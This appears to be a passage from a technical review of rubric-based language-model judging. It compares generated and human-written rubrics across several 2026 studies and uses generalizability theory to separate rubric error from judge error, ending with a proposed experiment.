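Asking a language model to proofread the rubric does not reliably solve the problem. Aich and colleagues planted known faults in rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault or say there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the unaltered rubrics as sound.

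### Generated and human rubrics compared

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), the generated rubrics were too strict. Across three Claude judges, six hand-written checks passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports, while twelve generated checks passed 0% to 4.2%. Each extra check gives a correct report another chance to fail, and even the four highest-ranked generated checks passed only 20.8%. The generated checks also caught every flawed report, but so would any rubric that rejects nearly everything. Without a rubric, the judges passed every correct report, but also 75% to 100% of the reports that had missed a finding.

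Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with human preferences, covering chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. They kept only difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. For each question, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their drafts. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria.

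Seven models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge chose the answer people preferred.

| Generator and judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
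| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge, scored 13 points higher with human rubrics than Gemini 3 Pro did with its own, so on this benchmark a good rubric mattered more than a better judge. Human evaluators also did worse with generated rubrics. On a sample of 100 pairs, they chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's.

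The gap between human and generated rubrics would probably be smaller on ordinary material. Zhang and colleagues had selected pairs in which the worse answer looks better, so two judges scored about 40% without a rubric, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The human rubrics were also reviewed and spot-checked against model answers, while the generated ones are usually first drafts.

One question in the benchmark reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate. Some users would prefer an estimate with a stated assumption, so this case partly reflects the annotators' taste. Taste is a less plausible explanation for safety questions, where generated rubrics often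 reward an answer for doing what the user requested even when it should refuse. With one method, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25.3% of the safety pairs using its own rubrics and on 91.3% using human ones.

Zhang and colleagues also matched individual generated criteria to human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria had no human counterpart. The paper calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, but many may be reasonable. If a generator writes 15 criteria and people write 5, at least 10 will be unmatched unless several cover the same point. Ratings of the criteria are better evidence of a fault. Generated criteria were rated extremely rigid more often than human ones (12.8% against 7.7%), and unnecessary more often (17.9% against 10.1%).

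### Larger generators and more drafts

Each of the seven models judged with rubrics it had written itself, so changing the generator also changed the judge. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares rubrics on the same benchmark with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge throughout.

| Source of the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.2% |
| Rubric-ARM, a generator with 8 billion parameters | 52.0% |
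| GPT-OSS-120B itself | 59.0% |
| People | 83.1% |

Replacing the 8-billion-parameter generator with one fifteen times its size raised accuracy by 7 points and left a gap of 24 points. The two generators also differ in training, so the gain may not be due to size. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, reached 60.3% with its own rubrics, slightly less than the 61.1% it reached without rubrics. Newer models may write better rubrics, but the results so far give little reason to expect size alone to close the gap.

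Sampling more rubrics did not close the gap with human rubrics either. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed near 57%. Having the generator revise its rubric changed accuracy by one percentage point or less. With two randomly chosen human criteria, Gemini's accuracy was 75.4%, and with eight it was 85.3%. Extra samples can recover a criterion that the generator sometimes omits, but not one that it never produces, such as a requirement to refuse. They also add more of the unnecessary criteria that it often writes.

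*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric generator on several sampled drafts. It treats each draft as a partial view of what the question requires, and favours a rubric if an answer written to satisfy it also does well under the others. This training brought scores closer to those from expert rubrics without any new human labels, but the method still cannot detect a requirement that every draft omits.

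### Agreement within and between models

A generator may also write criteria that another model would apply differently. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mixtral 8x22B) each wrote criteria, usually five to eight per dataset, and then used them to score the texts. The four datasets covered dialogues, instruction-following answers, news summaries and biomedical summaries.

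Most of these criteria had a human counterpart. When the models saw only a description of the task, the share that did averaged between 67% and 92%, depending on the model. That is far higher than in *RubricBench*, probably because general criteria such as coherence and fluency apply to a whole dataset and are easy to guess. The measure also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model that wrote only "fluency" would score 100% if the human list included it.

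Siro and colleagues present mixed evidence that models apply their own criteria consistently, though they conclude that models do. They had each model score the texts with and without worked examples in the prompt. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the two sets of scores agreed on 41% to 92% of texts. The correlation between the two sets ranged from 0.25 to 0.95 and exceeded 0.8 in only 8 of the combinations. GPT-4o was generally more consistent than Llama.

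Agreement between models was weaker, and scores diverged from human ratings most on factual and specialised material. Even when models used the human criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 on dialogues and instruction following, about 0.5 on news summaries and below 0.3 on biomedical summaries. "Coherence" appeared in all four datasets, and models and people scored it similarly in dialogues but differently in summaries, where it depends on the structure of the whole text. A criterion can therefore have the same name as a human one but measure something else. If an evaluator replaces the judge but keeps a rubric worded this generally, the standard may change too.

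### Rubrics that make a judge less accurate

A weak rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, each judging with rubrics it had written, on the 350 pairs in JudgeBench and about 10,200 human preferences from the PPE collection. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

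| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined (best version) | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the question alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points. Results below 50% could mean that these rubrics favoured the worse answer, but they could also be due to ties. The judge prefers an answer only if its total is strictly higher, and two answers from the same model can easily meet the same general criteria. If the study counted ties as errors, a rubric that barely distinguished better answers from worse ones would score below 50% even without favouring the worse ones.

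Shen and colleagues' refinement method targets these ties. The generator receives eight sample answers and splits any criterion that more than two of them meet into narrower ones. It then discards criteria that duplicate others and criteria that score an answer from the small Llama 3 8B above one from GPT-4o. On JudgeBench, this increased the average number of criteria per rubric from 7.4 to about 20.

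The method also reduces the weight of criteria that tend to err together. The reason comes from an upper limit on the probability of preferring the wrong answer, $e^{-\Xi/2}$, with

$$\Xi = \frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w},$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion favours the better answer, and $\Sigma$ describes how the criteria's errors vary together. If the criteria are equally weighted and equally good, $\Xi$ is proportional to their effective number, calculated as for a panel of judges, so ten criteria whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.8 independent ones. A criterion that favours the worse answer has a negative $\mu$ and lowers the total.

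Much of the improvement on JudgeBench depended on which models wrote the sample answers. The refined rubrics raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 17.7 points over no rubric when the samples came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by only 6.7 points when they all came from GPT-4o. JudgeBench questions have correct answers, so Gemini's samples may have helped GPT-4o by showing it the solution. That would still be useful to an evaluator, but it is different from having criteria for a good answer. Sun and colleagues reproduced the method on *RubricBench* with GPT-OSS-120B and got 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% from the model's ordinary rubrics.

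### Using human rubrics for similar questions

One way to address these failures is to show the generator rubrics that experts wrote for similar questions. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested this on HealthBench, with Qwen3-14B as the generator and the smaller Qwen3-4B as the judge. For each new question, it retrieved 20 similar ones and put their physician-written rubrics in the prompt. The generator decoded greedily, so the results describe one rubric per question.

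| | Question alone | With retrieved rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' criteria missed | 56.4% | 41.2% |
| Generated criteria without a counterpart | 55.7% | 41.6% |
| Pairs of generated criteria that overlap | 12.6% | 17.0% |
| Rank correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics | 0.426 | 0.545 |

Retrieval recovered about a quarter of the missed criteria but added repetition. The correlation rose but remained modest. Nobody measured how well two physicians' rubrics for the same question would correlate, so the highest realistic value is unknown. The test also used one answer per question, so it doesn't show whether the generated rubrics would rank several answers to the same question correctly.

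A sample rubric in the paper has a more basic fault, in that five of its ten criteria have the wrong sign. The question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post without surgical equipment. The generator, working without examples, gave negative points to things a good answer does, such as −5 for "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". If the rubric were applied literally, an answer that did everything right would earn 17 points and lose 17, for a score of zero, while a dangerous answer could score higher. The rubric written with retrieved examples had one such error among twelve criteria, and the ideal answer would score 0.82 on it.

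Errors like these may explain why the average score was −0.035 with rubrics written without examples but 0.366 with the physicians' rubrics. Twenty random examples raised the average to 0.397 but the correlation only to 0.466. Any examples can teach the generator how points work, but most of the improvement in the rubric's criteria required examples from similar questions.

### Learning criteria from contrasting answers

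Sun and colleagues argue that rubric generators fail because they describe a good answer in general, when a rubric has to separate two answers that are close in quality. Their system, Support Vector Rubrics, builds a bank of criteria from 36,591 pairs in which people preferred one answer, instead of writing a new rubric for each question. For each pair, a language model proposes criteria that tell the two answers apart. The system then trains a selector and a set of weights, and finds the pairs it still gets wrong or barely right. It generates plausible but inferior answers to those questions and adds criteria that separate them from better ones.

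For a new question $x$, the selector chooses six criteria, and the system compares answers $a$ and $b$ by calculating

$$F(x,a,b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x,a,b).$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is the relevance of criterion $i$ to the question, $w_i$ is its learned weight, and $z_i$ is the judge's comparison of the two answers on that criterion. If only one answer passes, $z_i$ moves by 1 towards it. The judge also picks the better answer on that criterion, which moves $z_i$ by 0.25 towards that answer and breaks many ties. The system selects $a$ if $F$ is positive.

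With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this reached 82.8% on *RubricBench*, compared with 83.1% using human rubrics and 59.0% using the model's own, so it closed almost all of the 24-point gap. The main exception was safety, where it reached 83.8%, compared with 92.5% using human rubrics.

The result shows that a judge can improve a lot even when no expert writes a rubric for each question. It doesn't show that the learned criteria are as good as the human ones, since the system also learns weights and uses direct comparisons. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, one of the collections Zhang and colleagues used to build *RubricBench*. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long word sequences with the benchmarks, but the remaining pairs may still resemble the benchmarks in their questions and their annotators' tastes. A test on preferences from an unrelated group of people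 would show how much of the gain depends on that similarity.

Both systems rely on human judgment collected in advance. One uses expert rubrics and the other uses human preferences. An evaluator has to collect one or the other before using these systems on a new subject that has neither.

### Predicting verdicts from the criterion alone

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that a rubric's wording may influence the verdict independently of the answer, a concern that applies to human rubrics too. They had Qwen2.5-7B judge answers from four small models against the physician-written criteria in HealthBench, then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the criterion's text alone. Its balanced accuracy was 0.80 to 0.88, where guessing would give 0.50.

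A perfect judge would also give predictable verdicts, because some criteria are much harder to meet than others. One HealthBench criterion penalises advising a woman in labour to treat a fever with steam from boiled herbs. Hardly any answers will do that, so "not met" is a safe prediction. Suppose 90% of answers meet each criterion in one half of the set, and 10% meet each criterion in the other half. A classifier that tells the two kinds of criteria apart will predict a perfect judge's verdicts with 90% accuracy. The classifier's success is therefore not evidence of a fault.

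The researchers recognised this problem and ran two further tests. In the first, Mistral-7B wrote two answers for each of 493 criteria, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge was right about both answers in 37.7% of cases, wrong about both in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in 44.4%. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of cases. About 60% of individual verdicts were correct. The difficulty of the criteria can't explain this, because both answers in a pair were judged against the same criterion. Some of Mistral's answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers inspected them. The most likely explanation is that this small judge is inaccurate, but that doesn't mean the wording of the criteria misled it.

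In the second test, the researchers reversed the criterion and kept the answer the same. The verdict changed as they expected for 16.8% of answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those from Llama. But the verdict needn't always change, because an answer that never mentions ibuprofen meets neither "recommends ibuprofen" nor "advises against ibuprofen". Nearly all of the unchanged verdicts were "not met" both times, as they would be in such cases.

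Human verdicts on the same answers and criteria would settle the question. If the text of a criterion predicted those verdicts as well as it predicts the judge's, the pattern would reflect how hard the criteria are to meet. If it predicted where the judge disagrees with people, the wording would be a likely source of the judge's errors.

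## Separating rubric error from judge error

A score can be wrong because of the rubric, the judge, or both. Rerunning the whole pipeline changes both at once, so the spread of the new scores doesn't show how much each contributed. Generalizability theory separates the two contributions. Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced it in 1963 to study the reliability of tests and ratings.

Generalizability theory gives each source of measurement error, such as the rater or the task, its own variance. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) contrasts it with classical test theory, which puts all measurement error into one term. A first study varies the sources of error on purpose and estimates their variances. A second step, called a decision study, uses the estimates to predict the error of designs that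 nobody has run, such as one with twice as many raters.

### More rubrics or more judgments

Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ rubrics for one task, has the judge score a response $m$ times against each, and averages all the scores. The error variance of that average is

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{nm},$$

where $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between rubrics and $\sigma_J^2$ is the variance between repeated judgments on the same rubric. Extra judgments reduce only the second term, because a judge who applies a rubric five times repeats that rubric's error five times.

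Gerek and colleagues measured standard deviations on coding patches of 0.0200 between repeated judgments and 0.0814 between rubrics, which give rough values for both variances. Squaring 0.0200 gives a judgment variance $\sigma_J^2$ of 0.0004. The between-rubric figure was computed from averages of five judgments, so its square includes a fifth of the judgment variance. Subtracting that gives a rubric variance $\sigma_R^2$ of $0.0814^2 - 0.0004/5$, or about 0.0065.

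The table applies the formula to one patch. The last column gives the cost of scoring 15 patches for the same task, at the study's prices of $0.25 per rubric and $0.005 per judgment.

| Rubrics | Judgments per rubric | Standard error of a score | Cost for 15 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.083 | $0.33 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.081 | $0.63 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.081 | – |
| 5 | 1 | 0.037 | $1.63 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.036 | $3.13 |

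Even if greedy decoding removed all the judge's noise, it would lower the error of a single score only from 0.083 to 0.081. Judging once against each of five rubrics lowers the error to 0.037 and takes as many judge calls as five judgments on one rubric.

Rubrics cost more than judgments, so the best split also depends on price. If a rubric costs $c_R$ and one round of judgments costs $c_J$, the error for a given budget is lowest when

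$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_R\,\sigma_J^2}{c_J\,\sigma_R^2}}.$$

For a single patch, this gives about 1.8 judgments per rubric. For 15 patches that share rubrics, it gives less than one, so the evaluator should judge each patch once per rubric and use the rest of the budget for new rubrics.

These figures are illustrative, because they use the squares of average standard deviations, which are smaller than the average variances. The judge gave 275 of the 400 patches the same score in all five runs, so the noise came from the other 125, whose standard deviations must average about 0.064. The average judgment variance is therefore at least 0.0013, roughly three times the value used above. With 0.0013 in the formula, the error is about 0.088 for one rubric judged once and 0.04 for five rubrics judged once each, so the advantage of more rubrics remains. The rubric variance used above is also too low,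 but the published averages don't show by how much.

The formula also leaves out any fault that all of a generator's rubrics share.

### What cancels when two responses share a rubric

A rubric can be strict or lenient towards every response, and it can also favour one response over another. When two responses are scored with the same rubric, the overall strictness or leniency cancels out of the difference between their scores, but any advantage the rubric gives one response remains.

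The three rubrics drawn earlier for the sky question can illustrate this. Answer A is the original answer. Answer B says in plain words that sunlight contains all the visible colours, but never mentions scattering. Answer C names and explains Rayleigh scattering and says why the sky is not violet, but it uses technical language and doesn't list the colours in sunlight.

| Rubric draw | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | A minus B | A minus C |
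|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Third | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Answer A scores 0.50 higher than Answer B under every rubric, although both scores vary widely between rubrics. Whether Answer A beats Answer C depends on which rubric is sampled.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) distinguishes relative error, which remains in a comparison, from absolute error, which matters against a fixed pass mark. A developer who accepts every patch scoring above 0.80 faces the absolute error, none of which cancels.

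For the coding patches, the rubric variance of 0.0065 combines strictness and favouritism. The difference between two patches judged once on the same rubric would have a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.0004}$, or 0.028, if the variance were all strictness, and $\sqrt{2 \times 0.0069}$, or 0.117, if it were all favouritism. New rubrics reordered the patches far more often than repeated judgments did, so a substantial part of the rubric error must be favouritism, which doesn't cancel when patches are compared on the same rubric.

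### Error that more test items cannot remove

Anand studied the same kind of favouritism in judges. Nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) from 0 to 5, three times each, under one general rubric. The questions came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a set that Anand selected because systems' answers to them varied widely in quality. The analysis covers about 350,000 judgments.

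With a single judge, the reliability of the comparison between systems approaches a ceiling as the number of questions grows:

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems, and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ measures how much judges differ in which systems they score higher. Using more questions averages out a judge's mistakes on single answers, but not its bias toward one system's writing style.

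| Questions | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Anand's selected set | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

The six current judges are the better guide, because the other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model and a duplicate of one already on the panel. With those six, a single judge can pass the usual standard of 0.8 on three of the four sets. The result for MT-Bench is unclear, since its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87.

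The judging format mattered even more. When four judges compared each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline, the ceiling rose to 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000). This test had only 11 systems after incomplete data were dropped, but even the lower end of the interval is above every ceiling in the table. But this format introduced position bias, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

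Using MT-Bench's own prompt, scale and reference answers also raised its ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material. With 30 questions, the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Anand changed all three together, so the gain can't be attributed to the wording of the instructions alone.

Using a single rubric for a whole benchmark should limit reliability in the same way as using a single judge. Anand used one rubric throughout, so did not measure the size of this effect.

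The study also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench reported in papers. Their median was 0.17 points on the 0-to-5 scale, and all 17 were below 0.54, the smallest difference that one judge could reliably detect with MT-Bench's 80 questions. That threshold applies to claims meant to hold under other judges too. For a claim about one particular judge's preferences, the published variances imply a threshold of about 0.25, still above the median improvement.

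Other studies disagree about how much the choice of judge matters. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judges rated 141 responses for safety. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the average rating, disagreements over particular responses for another 16.7%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

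*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found almost no benefit from extra judges on 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Reliability was 0.923 with two judges and 0.922 with six, and 73% of repeated gradings were identical. The tasks probably explain much of the difference from Messing's results. Messing's judges disagreed mainly about borderline refusals, whereas a detailed rubric for an exam question leaves less for the judge to decide. If such a rubric is wrong, however, every judge that follows it makes the same error, and reliability measured by agreement stays high.

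### Coefficients that describe the answers

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that some reliability coefficients carry little information about the judge. Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions by combining known claims, so the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers at a temperature of 1.0. The software could read its verdicts on 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong.

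One of the coefficients was KR-20, which measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank the answers:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right).$$

$K$ is the number of items, $p_j$ is the share of answers that meet item $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would have received the same mediocre value, so 0.52 does not measure the judge's reliability.

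The near-match is partly a coincidence. Independent errors would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.470, but the judge's errors clustered within answers, which raised it again. Zhu's simulations give stronger evidence, because KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, depending only on how widely the answers varied in quality. The intraclass correlation has the same weakness.

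Another of the coefficients, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, treats the ten items as a sample from a larger set of possible items and estimates how often a pass or fail on these ten would match the result on the whole set. For the correct verdicts it was only 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the pass mark. Since these verdicts contain no judge error, the shortfall comes from the choice of items and gives a rough, model-based estimate of rubric error. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary answers. Zhu included claims at random, so an answer that met one item was little more likely to meet the others, whereas a good real answer tends to meet most of them.

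We learn much more about the judge by comparing its verdicts with the correct ones. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those items might remove a good share of the errors.

An evaluator without correct labels can still vary the wording of the judge's instructions. Repeating a deterministic judge always gives perfect agreement, but rewording its instructions can change its verdicts. Zhu tested this only in simulation, where three wordings were too few for a precise estimate. The reliability coefficient averaged 0.865 but ranged from 0.667 to 0.988 across the middle 90% of simulated studies.

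### Twelve judges on the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments with real judges and human scores. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, then had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored each essay at least three times, at a temperature of 0.7.

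On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 below, a difference of 219 points. The judges' correlations with human scores would not have revealed this difference, because all 12 were between 0.47 and 0.56.

| Source of variation, Portuguese essays | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
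| How harsh each judge is overall | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judges' disagreements over particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated calls to the same judge | 1,877 | 7.8% |
| Differences between topics | 836 | 3.5% |
| Judges' disagreements over topics | 245 | 1.0% |

The arithmetic is the same as for rubrics. If an evaluator picks one of these judges at random and calls it once, the standard error relative to the panel's average is about 98 points. Calling that judge an unlimited number of times lowers the error only to about 88 points, while calling five judges once each lowers it to about 44.

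The temperature setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated calls, depending on the judge. For each of the 11 judges tested at temperatures of both 0 and 0.7, the average score differed by no more than nine points between the two settings. Greedy decoding would therefore have made these judges more repeatable but left them about as harsh.

Nine judges met the usual 0.80 standard for self-consistency with one call, and the other three needed two. They did less well on accuracy. On three of the four sets of English essays, the best judge came no closer to the human scores than a second trained person did.

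Calibration on 100 essays with human scores reduced the typical error on new Portuguese essays from 191 points to 160. This calibration subtracts a judge's average harshness, so it does not correct disagreements over particular essays. Some of the remaining error may come from the human scores, which were taken from practice websites that published no information about individual raters.

The audit also found that judges react differently to a change of rubric. When Sunkavalli replaced the five-part Portuguese rubric with one overall score, some judges became harsher and others more lenient, with shifts ranging from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Rewriting the rubric left the order from harshest to most lenient almost unchanged in Portuguese (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed it much more in English (0.56). An evaluator therefore can't measure rubric error with one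 judge and assume it will be the same for another.

### Studies that vary part of the pipeline

Several studies change either the model that writes the rubrics or the judge, and hold the other fixed. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and changed the rubric writer. Agreement with human preferences was 75.9% without a rubric, 77.5% with rubrics from the small Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% with GPT-5's and 79.2% with Gemini's own. Sun and colleagues instead gave their learned criteria to five judges. The judges' average accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 57.3% when they wrote their own rubrics, so the benefit did not depend on one judge.

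The rubric generator may also affect how consistent the judge is. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 checked each criterion five times. Its verdicts varied on 2% of the criteria from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those from Qwen3-32B. This is suggestive at best, because the test used only 100 criteria from each generator, but clearer criteria would plausibly lead to more consistent verdicts.

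*RubricsTree* (2026) tested five temperatures and four judges but changed one factor at a time, so it can't show whether, for example, temperature matters more for a small judge than for a large one. Messing combined different prompts, temperatures and judges, but kept the same rubric in every version of the prompt.

The table lists the studies that come closest to testing the full design.

| Study | New rubric draws | Different generators | Different judges | Different temperatures | Checked against |
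|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerek and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Software tests |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | No | Yes | No | No | Human preferences |
| Sun and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | Human preferences |
| Li and colleagues, on grading scales | No | No | Yes | Yes | Human scores |
| Messing, safety ratings | No | No | Yes | Yes | No labels |

A search of recent preprints found no study that combines all four factors on the same responses, although one may exist.

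### An experiment that would test the common design

Coding tasks are a convenient place to start because public collections contain many patches with known test results. A researcher could take 100 tasks with eight patches each, some that pass the tests and some that fail. A small and a large generator would each write five rubrics per task. A small and a large judge would each score every patch against every rubric for its task, three times at a temperature of 0 and three times at 1.

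This comes to 1,000 rubrics and 96,000 judgments, which would cost about $730 at the prices in the coding study. Sunkavalli's audit used 110,571 calls and cost about $460, so the scale is realistic.

For each combination of generator, judge and temperature, the researcher would split the score of patch $p$ under rubric $r$ in judgment $k$ into four parts:

$$X_{prk} = \mu_p + \rho_r + \pi_{pr} + \varepsilon_{prk}.$$

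Here $\mu_p$ is the patch's average score over all the rubrics the generator might write, $\rho_r$ is the rubric's general leniency, $\pi_{pr}$ is its favouritism towards that patch, and $\varepsilon_{prk}$ is the judgment noise. Lowering the temperature should shrink the noise, and the experiment would show whether it changes anything else.

Five draws per task are enough if the researcher pools the results across tasks. Each task gives four degrees of freedom, for a total of 400, which would put the standard error of a rubric variance at roughly 7% of its value. Zhu's three wordings left only two degrees of freedom for the whole study.

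The main comparison would give both arms the same number of judge calls. One arm would average three greedy scores on a single rubric, and the other would average one greedy score on each of three rubrics. We would measure how often each arm scores a patch that passes the tests higher than one that fails. If three rubrics did clearly better, the difference would show how much accuracy the common design loses by drawing only one rubric, and if the arms did equally well, that loss would be small.

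Open-weight models from one family would let the researcher choose the temperature and compare sizes without also changing the developer. Each repeated call must also generate a new response. In Anand's study, the service initially returned saved copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent until the response identifiers showed that the responses were copies.

The judge also needs all the information required to apply the rubric, because missing information can easily look like judge error. *RubricCraft* (2026) graded 242 spreadsheet outputs three times under each of four rubric conditions. When the files lacked computed values, the judge using the paper's own rubrics gave unstable verdicts on 14.5% to 16.5% of the outputs and passed 43% to 62% of the wrong ones. With the values filled in, the average grades from the three runs differed by at most 0.9 percentage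 points.

Adding a greedy rubric from each generator would show whether the generator's most probable rubric is typical of its sampled ones. Adding expert rubrics for some tasks would help expose requirements that every generated rubric leaves out. The researcher should also repeat the experiment on open-ended answers with human labels.

The results for the two judges could then help the developer choose between a larger judge and more or better rubrics. If new rubrics reordered the patches much more often under the small judge than under the large one, a larger judge might help more than additional rubrics. If the rankings changed equally often under both, a larger judge would not solve the problem, and the developer would have to sample more rubrics or write better ones.
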